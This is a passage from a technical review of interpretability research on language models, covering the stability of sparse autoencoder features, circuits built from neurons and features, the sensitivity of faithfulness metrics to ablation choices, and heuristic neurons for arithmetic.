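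SAEs with a random decoder or encoder did not do much worse than the trained SAE at sparse probing, which tests whether the single best feature can identify a concept such as a review's sentiment. With 225 active features, the trained SAE and the random decoder both scored 0.70, and the random encoder scored 0.65. Guessing scores 0.50. With so many features to choose from, some will correlate with the concept by chance, so a researcher who searches a dictionary for a "sentiment feature" will probably find one whether or not the SAE learned anything about sentiment.

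Korznikov and colleagues also ran a harder version of their test with 3,200 known directions, some of them active thousands of times as often as others. All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An SAE could miss rare variables in a language model in the same way without much effect on the reconstruction.

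### The same data with a different seed

If an SAE finds the model's own variables, its random starting weights should have little effect on which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired the features one to one to maximise average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the 32,768 features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent.

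Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in an SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words.

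In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Features reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study, though the dictionaries were half the size and only the decoder directions had to match.

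The unstable features also mattered less. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues more than compensated for this difference by removing four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the stable features still did much more damage to both reconstruction and next-token prediction. The unstable features mostly responded to things like punctuation and word fragments.

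To explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions could point anywhere, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the first 80 almost every time, but the features for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions in one plane overlap heavily, so an SAE can represent the plane with many different sets of features.

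Something like this may happen in GPT-2, where the space covered by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for those of another. But that space is far bigger than a plane, with an effective dimension 59 to 65 per cent of the residual stream's (roughly 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions), so some overlap between seeds is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues present this as evidence for one cause of instability and don't claim it explains every unstable feature. This result fits Li's finding that SAEs with different seeds divide much the same connections among different features.

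Stability across seeds distinguished a trained model from a random one. When the procedure was repeated on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. A feature that reappears across seeds is therefore more likely to reflect something the model learned than one that only has a good description.

But how many features reappear depends on the SAE as well as the model. At similar sparsity, a ReLU SAE on the same GPT-2 layer had 81 per cent stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for the TopK SAE. The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gemma-2-2B SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens.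 With 5 million tokens, the loss after a splice was close to the larger run's, but only 2 per cent of features strictly matched. With 50 million, 29 per cent did. They also proved that two such SAEs converge on the same features as the data grow, but the proof assumes the disputed point that the training objective has a single best dictionary.

### Splitting and absorption

The features also change with the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, a general feature in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports an example in a model that turns whole texts into vectors. An SAE with 512 features had one for the prefix "a", which was active on 96 per cent of the "ab" examples, 88 per cent of "ap" and 99 per cent of "as". In an SAE with 2,048 features, the closest equivalent was active on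 only 24, 34 and 39 per cent. Three new features, one for each of these longer prefixes, were active on most of the remaining examples.

In absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, in which a feature for words starting with "L" may fail to activate on "lion" because the SAE also has a feature for that word. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "lion" as one unit of a "starts with L" direction plus one unit of a "lion" direction at right angles to it. Two separate features would have activations that add up to 2, while a single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions would need an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. The model may well represent the first letter of "lion" just as it does for other words, even though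 the SAE includes that information in the "lion" feature.

SAEs don't obviously converge on one set of features as their dictionaries grow. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE features are not canonical, because they vary with dictionary size and researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. They also used a second "meta SAE" to break features down into component features. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random seeds agreed less as their dictionaries grew.

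### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that all this variation is compatible with a single underlying set of features, which they call atoms. They assume that every representation has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) aᵢ,

where the M directions aᵢ are the atoms and at most K of the activations zᵢ are above zero for any one input. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough for the activations to be recoverable from f(x).

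If the inputs are varied enough to use every combination of K atoms, no other exact dictionary can use fewer than K active directions per input. Any exact dictionary with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K at once. By analogy, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save a word by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree standing alone, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", which would make the description twice as long. The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries that use equally few directions at once, and it doesn't show that a real model has atoms.

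Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every atom. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained SAE with m features still recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, T(m) is the total of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. As the SAE grows, it should recover more and more atoms, starting with the commonest. The guarantee is weak, however. If the shares fall off as 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of m, which for 131,072 features is about 360, times some constant. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more.

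If the theory is right, common features in small SAEs should persist in all larger ones, SAEs trained on different texts should share features, and a general feature lost through splitting should eventually return. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, while the principal components of the same data in most cases shared almost none. The feature for "a" also returned, and in the largest SAE it was active on 95 per cent of "ab", 93 per cent of "ap" and 98 per cent of "as" examples.

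The return of the "a" feature is the most striking result, because a theory in which features only get narrower would not predict it. Part of the explanation is the limit on active features, which Peng and colleagues had set at 32 for the smaller SAEs and 128 for the largest. When they raised the limit to 128 for the smaller SAEs, the feature no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. At least in this case, the splitting came from too strict a limit.

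There are gaps between these tests and the claim that a language model's predictions are built from atoms. Embedding models don't predict the next token, and Peng and colleagues leave residual streams for future work. The persistent 70 per cent amounts to about 2,900 features, or 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. Absorption is also harder to dismiss than splitting. If a child feature c, such as "lion", is active only when its parent p is, then

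z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p − z_c) a_p + z_c (a_c + a_p).

The right-hand side is the absorbed version, in which the parent is weaker or inactive whenever the child is active. It describes the activation equally well as long as z_p − z_c is never negative. Peng and colleagues rule it out by assuming that a child is sometimes more strongly active than its parent, which may or may not hold for real features.

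### Does the model use them?

A stable feature could still be something the model represents but never uses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tested SAEs on a task where earlier work had identified much of the computation. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". The relevant variables are the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of them comes first.

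Makelov and colleagues used labels for these three variables to compute a supervised dictionary, then compared SAEs with it. They tested whether reconstructions preserved the behaviour, whether swapping a few features could change a variable, and whether the features' labels agreed with their effects. They searched for the best features to swap in each prompt, so an SAE could succeed even if it divided the information in an unexpected way.

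The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests. The SAEs contained interpretable features for the task but were less effective for controlling the model, and SAEs trained on general web text required changes to more features than SAEs trained on the task's own sentences. A good sparse description of these activations therefore existed, but SAE training did not find it. When two variables mattered, the task-specific SAEs tended to learn only the one with the slightly larger effect on the activation. They also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into many features with no clear meaning. Both problems also appeared in toy models.

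Later work has tested many more features for causal use. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its close variants, whose expected effect is obvious. They removed these features one at a time. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, the word's logit fell significantly more than when they removed other features with similar activations.

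The effect depended on depth. In Gemma-2-2B with one family of SAEs, the average fall was 0.02 in the first quarter of layers and 0.26 in the last quarter, which lowers the word's odds relative to an unaffected token by about 2 and 23 per cent respectively. Removing early features caused more disruption in the layers that followed, but early features also have more layers after them to disrupt.

"Necessary" is a strong word for these effects, because most words kept a rank within twice the original, as read from the layer where the feature was removed. The share was 62 to 71 per cent in Gemma-2 models with the same SAE family and 96 to 98 per cent with the LlamaScope SAEs. The LlamaScope SAEs belong to different language models, which could explain some of the gap, but two SAE families also gave different causal effects for the same words within the same Gemma models. Cho and colleagues had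 chosen features whose directions resemble a word's embedding, and removing such a direction might lower the word's logit whether or not the model uses the feature. The effect stayed significant in eight of nine cases when compared with the effect of removing other directions that resembled embeddings equally well.

A causal effect can also vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested features of Gemma-2-2B by removing each one in many prompts and comparing the resulting changes in all the logits. Few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. Effects varied most for features involved in copying a word or applying a rule given in the prompt, and were more consistent for features involved in facts such as which country a city is in. This doesn't show that the copying features are artefacts, because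 a variable that means "copy the word after the earlier match" should raise a different word each time. But such a feature can't be described by listing the words it promotes.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as the complete list of what the model uses. Several different decompositions can then correctly describe what the same model does. Suppose later layers read two numbers, x and y, from a plane in the residual stream. One SAE might represent x and y, and another x + y and x − y. Removing a feature changes the activation differently in each, but someone using either SAE could predict the result correctly.

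This is a reasonable defence of causal experiments with SAEs, but accepting it means giving up much of the first picture of next-token prediction, in which a few describable parts produce each prediction. "The model has a feature for X" becomes a statement about the model and one particular SAE. A missing feature no longer shows that the model lacks the variable. The size of a circuit also depends partly on the SAE, because one that has absorbed "starts with L" into features for fifty separate words may need fifty features where another needs one.

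The defence also requires a causal test for each SAE, since Cho and colleagues found that results from one may not carry over to another. A successful edit is only modest evidence for the individual features, because SAEs with a random encoder or decoder scored around 0.6 on editing, compared with 0.72 for a trained one. Neurons don't depend on an SAE's seed and size, because they are part of the model itself.

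## Are neuron circuits as small, and do circuits recur across inputs?

One argument for SAEs is that circuits made of neurons are too large to explain anything. Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than SAE features to explain subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this gap came from how researchers had chosen and scored the neurons. If they are right, researchers can find small circuits without an SAE's reconstruction error or its dependence on the random seed.

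### Neurons before the down-projection

In the MLP layers, Marks and colleagues tested neurons that were coordinates of the layer's output, which have no nonlinearity of their own. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the layer, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection, the linear map from those activations to the layer's output.

In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP layer has 14,336 of these inner neurons and 4,096 output coordinates. A single neuron usually writes to all 4,096 coordinates, so describing its effect can take thousands of them.

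Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a model over a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M, using the same four types of sentence. They chose units using 300 sentence pairs and tested the circuits on 40 others. At similar faithfulness and completeness, circuits of inner activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The ratio was similar in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama, however, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when they scored units with integrated gradients.

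### How RelP scores a neuron

Integrated gradients took ten backward passes in this experiment, and its estimates can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues therefore switched to RelP (relevance patching), which needs only one. RelP replaces each nonlinear operation with a simpler one that gives the same value on the current input, then takes gradients through the simplified model.

| Operation | What it computes | What RelP holds constant |
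|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | each coordinate divided by the overall size of the vector | the size |
| SiLU | x · σ(x) | σ(x) |
| Attention | a weighted sum of values from earlier positions | the weights |

SiLU, the nonlinearity in Llama's MLPs, multiplies x by σ(x), a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, at x = −1.28. Its slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient attributes none of the output to the input. RelP keeps σ(−1.28) fixed at about 0.22 and treats the function as 0.22x, which attributes the whole −0.28 to the input.

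Llama's MLPs are also gated, meaning that each neuron's activation is SiLU(g) · u, where g and u are computed from the same input. If g = 2 and u = 3, then σ(g) is about 0.88 and the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 5.28 for g and 5.28 for u, which together are twice the activation. RelP halves both gradients so that the two contributions sum to the activation.

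The score of a neuron v is then

(v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v,

where x and x′ are the two sentences of a pair and the gradient of m comes from the simplified model. Because the attention weights are constant, a neuron gets no credit for changing where a head attends, which is also a limitation of attribution graphs. But Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to choose neurons. They measured faithfulness on the original model, where a bad choice would have lowered the score.

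### Two hundred neurons for agreement

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement sentences. RelP only slightly improved circuits of SAE features on MLP outputs and did not improve those on the residual stream, so neuron circuits became about as small as SAE circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, neuron circuits were nearly as small as circuits from SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer, and the larger SAEs did not give noticeably smaller circuits than the smaller ones.

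Arora and colleagues also scored units without matched pairs of sentences, using only the original sentences and putting zero in place of the second sentence's activations. MLP neurons again needed smaller circuits than the other units they tested.

So a small circuit doesn't require an SAE, at least for this task in these models. This makes the contrast in the original agreement experiment weaker evidence for features than it seemed. It is less clear that neurons would do as well in the smallest models, because Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may have made neurons sparser, and neither Pythia nor GPT-2 has gated MLPs.

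The 200 neurons are also only part of the mechanism. These circuits contain only MLP neurons, and the test ablates only the MLP neurons outside the circuit, so all the attention heads keep running. The heads must carry the subject's number to the position before the verb, and a list of neurons doesn't show how. Marks and colleagues included attention features in their circuits, so their count of under 100 nodes covers more of the computation.

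### Small but hard to read

Some of the neurons have clear roles in subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues examined a larger, 500-node circuit for sentence openings like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition after it, the important neurons are mostly in middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One is active on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons are in late layers and respond to whether the coming verb is singular or plural.

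Many neurons are harder to describe, partly because a gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs often have unrelated meanings. One important neuron is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Another is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The automatic description of a third does little to explain a verb ending, since it begins with production processes in the chemical industry.

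The connections are a bigger obstacle. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and estimated the direct effect of each on the others, which gave up to 500,000 possible edges per sentence. Their best method needed roughly 100,000 edges to keep more than 80 per cent of the model's performance. A circuit can therefore have few active units but many connections between them, as Farnik and colleagues also found with SAE features. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways of grouping and describing them.

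### From Dallas to Austin

The same difficulty arises in a task with an obvious intermediate step. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could first work out "Texas" and then "Austin". Anthropic's researchers had already traced these steps in a different model, using a cross-layer transcoder. Arora and colleagues looked for them in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this kind.

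For the Dallas question, they kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens, except for 12 that they excluded by hand. From the remaining 257, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups, all except "state", changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their labels. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron had a surprisingly large effect, switching the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions.

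This is good evidence that some individual neurons carry the intermediate steps. But the interpretation covers only 9 per cent of the circuit's neurons, and the researchers chose those neurons knowing which steps they were looking for. Nobody has said what the other 234 contribute.

### Do the same units recur?

The agreement circuit worked on sentences that Arora and colleagues had not used to find it, but those sentences followed the same templates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Li and Subramani, tests more varied tasks on five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task that Makelov and colleagues used in GPT-2 small, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of a school science exam.

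They first built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, keeping the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores. The task circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of these. A task is consistent if its examples mostly use the same units, which they measure as

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|,

where Cᵢ is the circuit for example i and the bars count units. If every example's circuit has 100 units and on average 80 of them belong to the task circuit, reuse is 80 per cent.

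A circuit is specific if removing it lowers accuracy on its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. The specificity gap is the difference between the two drops. For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 30 points on average, the gap is 40 points.

Li and Subramani also measured necessity, which is the extra accuracy lost by removing the task circuit rather than a random set of the same size and type, divided by normal accuracy. They made all these measurements on whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) and on individual MLP neurons. They scored units with RelP and with EAP-IG, a form of integrated gradients that moves gradually from one input's token embeddings to the other's.

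| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap | Mean necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 0.56 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 0.11 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 0.49 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 0.50 |

Component circuits recur across examples but hardly distinguish one task from another. Neuron circuits distinguish tasks well but barely recur.

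Circuits in the Gemma models share many components because they include most of the model's MLP layers. In Gemma 2 2B, an example's circuit contains about 24 of the model's 234 components (208 attention heads and 26 MLP layers). Under EAP-IG, between 20 and 24 of the components in the circuit were MLP layers, whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attends to the beginning-of-text marker.

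Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani identified components that appeared in every addition example but not in every example of another task. Removing these cut accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. For most other tasks, removing the components unique to the task reduced accuracy elsewhere about as much as on the task itself, or more.

### SAE features on the same tests

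SAE features might combine the strengths of both kinds of circuit, since a single feature can represent a variable that is spread over many neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma-2-2B, using residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 features in each of the 26 layers. They call the results preliminary.

Average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for components on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 4 per cent for neurons and 41 per cent for features. On Boolean logic and the two science exams, feature reuse was only 2 to 5 per cent. Wider SAEs, with about 65,000 features per layer, did not raise reuse on any of the three tasks Li and Subramani checked.

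Feature circuits were about as task-specific as neuron circuits. With features, removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy more than removing another task's circuit did, by a difference of 28.3 per cent of the task's normal accuracy. The difference was 29.7 per cent for neurons and −0.2 per cent for components.

Feature circuits were still smaller, averaging 226 features, while neuron circuits with similar necessity averaged 2,242 neurons. This is partly because Li and Subramani took the top 10 per cent of all 239,616 neurons but only the top 10 per cent of the features with a nonzero score, about 11,000 to 31,000 per example. The feature circuits therefore started roughly ten times smaller. Removing them still did as much damage, but this doesn't show how small a neuron circuit could have been.

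In the name task, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 per cent. But removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that different features determine the name in different examples. This is plausible, since the names change. However, removing the thousand or more highest-scoring features might ruin almost any prediction, so the drop in probability is weak support for their explanation.

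### Two scoring methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP often disagreed about which units belong in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the same model and task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by an average of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. If each circuit had 100 units, the two would share about 37 components or 28 neurons. The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

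The methods' component circuits also differ in how much they affect accuracy. Compared with the random control, removing the EAP-IG circuits lowered accuracy by a further 56 per cent of its normal level, but removing the RelP circuits lowered it by only a further 11 per cent. In these models, RelP seems to miss important components or to pick the same ones too rarely across examples. Arora and colleagues had found RelP at least competitive on a benchmark of circuits made of heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, where its average error was 0.08, no better than that of ordinary attribution patching.

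The disagreement over neurons is harder to explain, because the two sets of circuits are about equally necessary. They share about a quarter of their neurons, and losing those may account for most of the damage when either set is removed. Or the model may depend on so many neurons that losing either set is enough to make it fail. Removing the shared neurons separately from the rest would help decide between these explanations.

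### The ablation is part of the question

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers ablate everything outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested a circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit, had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages at particular token positions, and reported that the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the logit difference between the correct and wrong names.

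Miller and colleagues made other reasonable ablation choices and got quite different scores, some above 100 per cent and some below zero. When they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the median score was well over 100 per cent, even though Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections. Replacing activations with those from another prompt, or ablating at every token position, lowered the score.

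A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so dividing one average by the other gives 100 per cent. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 300, gives 187.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore look faithful on average while matching the model poorly on many prompts.

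Miller and colleagues then used tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. One of these calculates, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. A connection from the input to an attention head carries each token's position, which is the same for every text of the same length. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another text therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zero destroys the position information and breaks the model. Both tests are correct, but the first detects only information that differs between texts, while the second also detects information they share. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried found it perfectly.

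The agreement circuits have the same ambiguity. Activations averaged over agreement sentences still encode that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons in Llama explain the choice between "is" and "are" but not why the model predicts a verb at all.

However, Li and Subramani's main conclusions held when they repeated their tests with averages in place of zeros. Under EAP-IG, the specificity gap rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points for components and from 29.4 to 36.1 points for neurons.

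### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if researchers agreed on one ablation method, more than one circuit might still be correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

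Méloux and colleagues also found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as "true", and AND if the cutoff is 1.5. Later neurons can often fit either interpretation, because XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways.

The problem got worse with size, and the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when they trained one network to compute several functions at once, which suggests that fewer explanations fit a network that has to compute more functions. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

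These counts probably exaggerate the number of different mechanisms. Adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, and Méloux and colleagues did not require the rest of the network to fail when they removed the circuit. That requirement, a completeness test, would rule out many of the 85. They suggest stricter criteria like this and caution that language models may behave differently. But nobody has shown that the usual tests identify a unique circuit in a language model, and the low overlap between EAP-IG and RelP gives some reason to doubt that they do.

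### What low reuse could mean

Li and Subramani found that only about 4 per cent of an example's neuron circuit belongs to the task circuit. This seems to conflict with the 200 neurons that explained agreement on new sentences. Part of the difference is size, because a circuit with 10 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's neurons has about 24,000. If the same 200 neurons produced the behaviour in every example and the rest were included because of noise in the scores, reuse could be below 1 per cent even though the mechanism never changed.

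That can't be the full explanation, because a small core of this kind would still matter under a stricter definition of the task circuit. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear in 85 per cent of examples instead of half, necessity fell from about 51 points to between 5 and 19. On these tasks, the neurons that almost always recur don't seem to account for most of the circuit's necessity by themselves.

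Neurons may be too small a unit. If the model spreads one variable over ten neurons, and each is among the highest-scoring in 40 per cent of examples, none of them would enter the task circuit, even though every example uses the same variable. SAE features should fix this if they combine the ten neurons. The rise from 4 to 41 per cent on addition fits this explanation, but the tiny change on the science exams doesn't.

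Redundancy would also lower reuse, since small differences in score could decide which of several interchangeable neurons were selected. This would be consistent with the disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP. Language models also have backup attention heads that take over when others fail. But on most tasks, removing the recurring neurons greatly reduced accuracy, so the remaining neurons cannot fully replace them.

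Low reuse follows more directly if the model uses heuristics, because different inputs trigger different rules. The sums 12 + 15 and 47 + 63 might depend on neurons for different ranges or final digits, as some studies of arithmetic neurons suggest. For the science exams, low reuse may just mean that each question needs different facts. Measuring reuse within groups of similar inputs would help separate these explanations. If sums with the same final digits share most of their neurons and other sums do not, the model is probably using narrow rules.

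## When does a model combine many heuristics instead of running one algorithm?

An algorithm applies the same steps to every input it covers. For example, someone who adds 36 and 59 by the school method adds the last digits to get 15, writes 5, carries 1 and adds the tens. A model could instead reach 95 by combining heuristics, such as one that favours answers near 90 and another that favours answers ending in 5. Different sums would then depend on different neurons, which is one explanation for the low reuse that Li and Subramani found.

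Both methods can be right nearly all the time, so they are easier to tell apart by how they fail than by their accuracy. A model that used the school method and lost its carrying step would still get 21 + 34 right but would fail on every sum that needs a carry. A model with separate heuristics would fail on scattered sums where its rules were missing or too weak, and removing a few of its neurons should mainly reduce accuracy on the inputs that activate them.

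A single algorithm and a set of heuristics should also generalise differently. The school method works for numbers of any length, while a rule for answers between 150 and 180 is useless outside that range. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't repeat a step as often as a long input may require and has to do much of its work in parallel. A single algorithm may therefore appear inside the model as many small operations.

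### Predictions that match n-gram rules

The simplest heuristics for next-token prediction are n-gram rules, which predict the next token from what followed a short sequence in the training text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often such rules agree with a transformer. Each rule takes up to seven recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. The prediction is based on counts of what followed every matching passage in the training data. After "the tired dog", one rule might use all three tokens, while another allows any word in place of "tired".

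Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia. For each prediction on new text, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The table gives the share of predictions on which the rule's most likely token matched the model's.

| Rule used | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
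|---|---|---|
| Best of all the rules, chosen for each prediction | 79% | 68% |
| Best rule that uses an unbroken run of recent tokens, chosen for each prediction | 65% | 53% |
| One fixed rule: the longest recent run found in the training data | 57% | 44% |

The best rules often reproduced the model's mistakes. In one story, the rules and the model both predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to", but the next word was "climb". The rules matched the TinyStories model's predictions more often than the model predicted the right token, which it did only about 70 per cent of the time.

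However, the 79 per cent depends on choosing among several hundred rules after seeing the model's prediction. If ten rules each had an independent 20 per cent chance of naming the model's top token, at least one would do so 89 per cent of the time. Nguyen chose rules more strictly, by comparing whole probability distributions. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the average distance on TinyStories was 0.27 for the best rule and 0.47 for the fixed one. The rules therefore capture something about the predictions, but the method gives no way to know beforehand which rule will fit, so Nguyen calls them descriptions rather than explanations.

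Even perfect agreement wouldn't show how the model makes its predictions. It might predict "play" because it has stored what usually follows "loved to", or because a feature for enjoyment makes the names of activities more likely. Similarly, an earlier proof showed that transformers can represent any n-gram model, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) notes that this doesn't mean they rely on n-gram statistics in practice. When the next-token probabilities were arbitrary, transformers learned n-gram models less well than methods that simply count, so a transformer doesn't seem naturally suited to acting as a lookup table.

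Nguyen's results during training are also evidence against a fixed table of short phrases. The model's predictions first moved closer to the simple rules. Later they moved away from rules that use up to four tokens of context but kept moving closer to those that use six or seven. The rules fitted best on predictions that varied little across five training runs with differently shuffled data. On TinyStories, the rules' agreement with the model stayed at about 78 per cent for models from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

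### Heuristic neurons for arithmetic

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it uses heuristics. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) does this for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, all larger than most models in this report. The prompts had the form "226 − 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300 and answers that fit in one token. The main results are for Llama 3 8B.

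To find the circuit, they ran the model on one prompt and replaced the output of a single attention head or MLP layer with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how much this raised the probability of the second prompt's answer and lowered that of the first prompt's answer. Few heads mattered. The three that were important for all four operations copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position. The later MLP layers then produced the answer, which a linear classifier could read accurately from layer 16 onwards. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, measured with the logit of the correct answer relative to the highest logit.

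In each of those later MLP layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for a given operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of each of the 3,200 neurons across these layers for every pair of operands, and defined five types of heuristic from the patterns.

| Type | Example of when the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
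| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | One number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal |
| Several results (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

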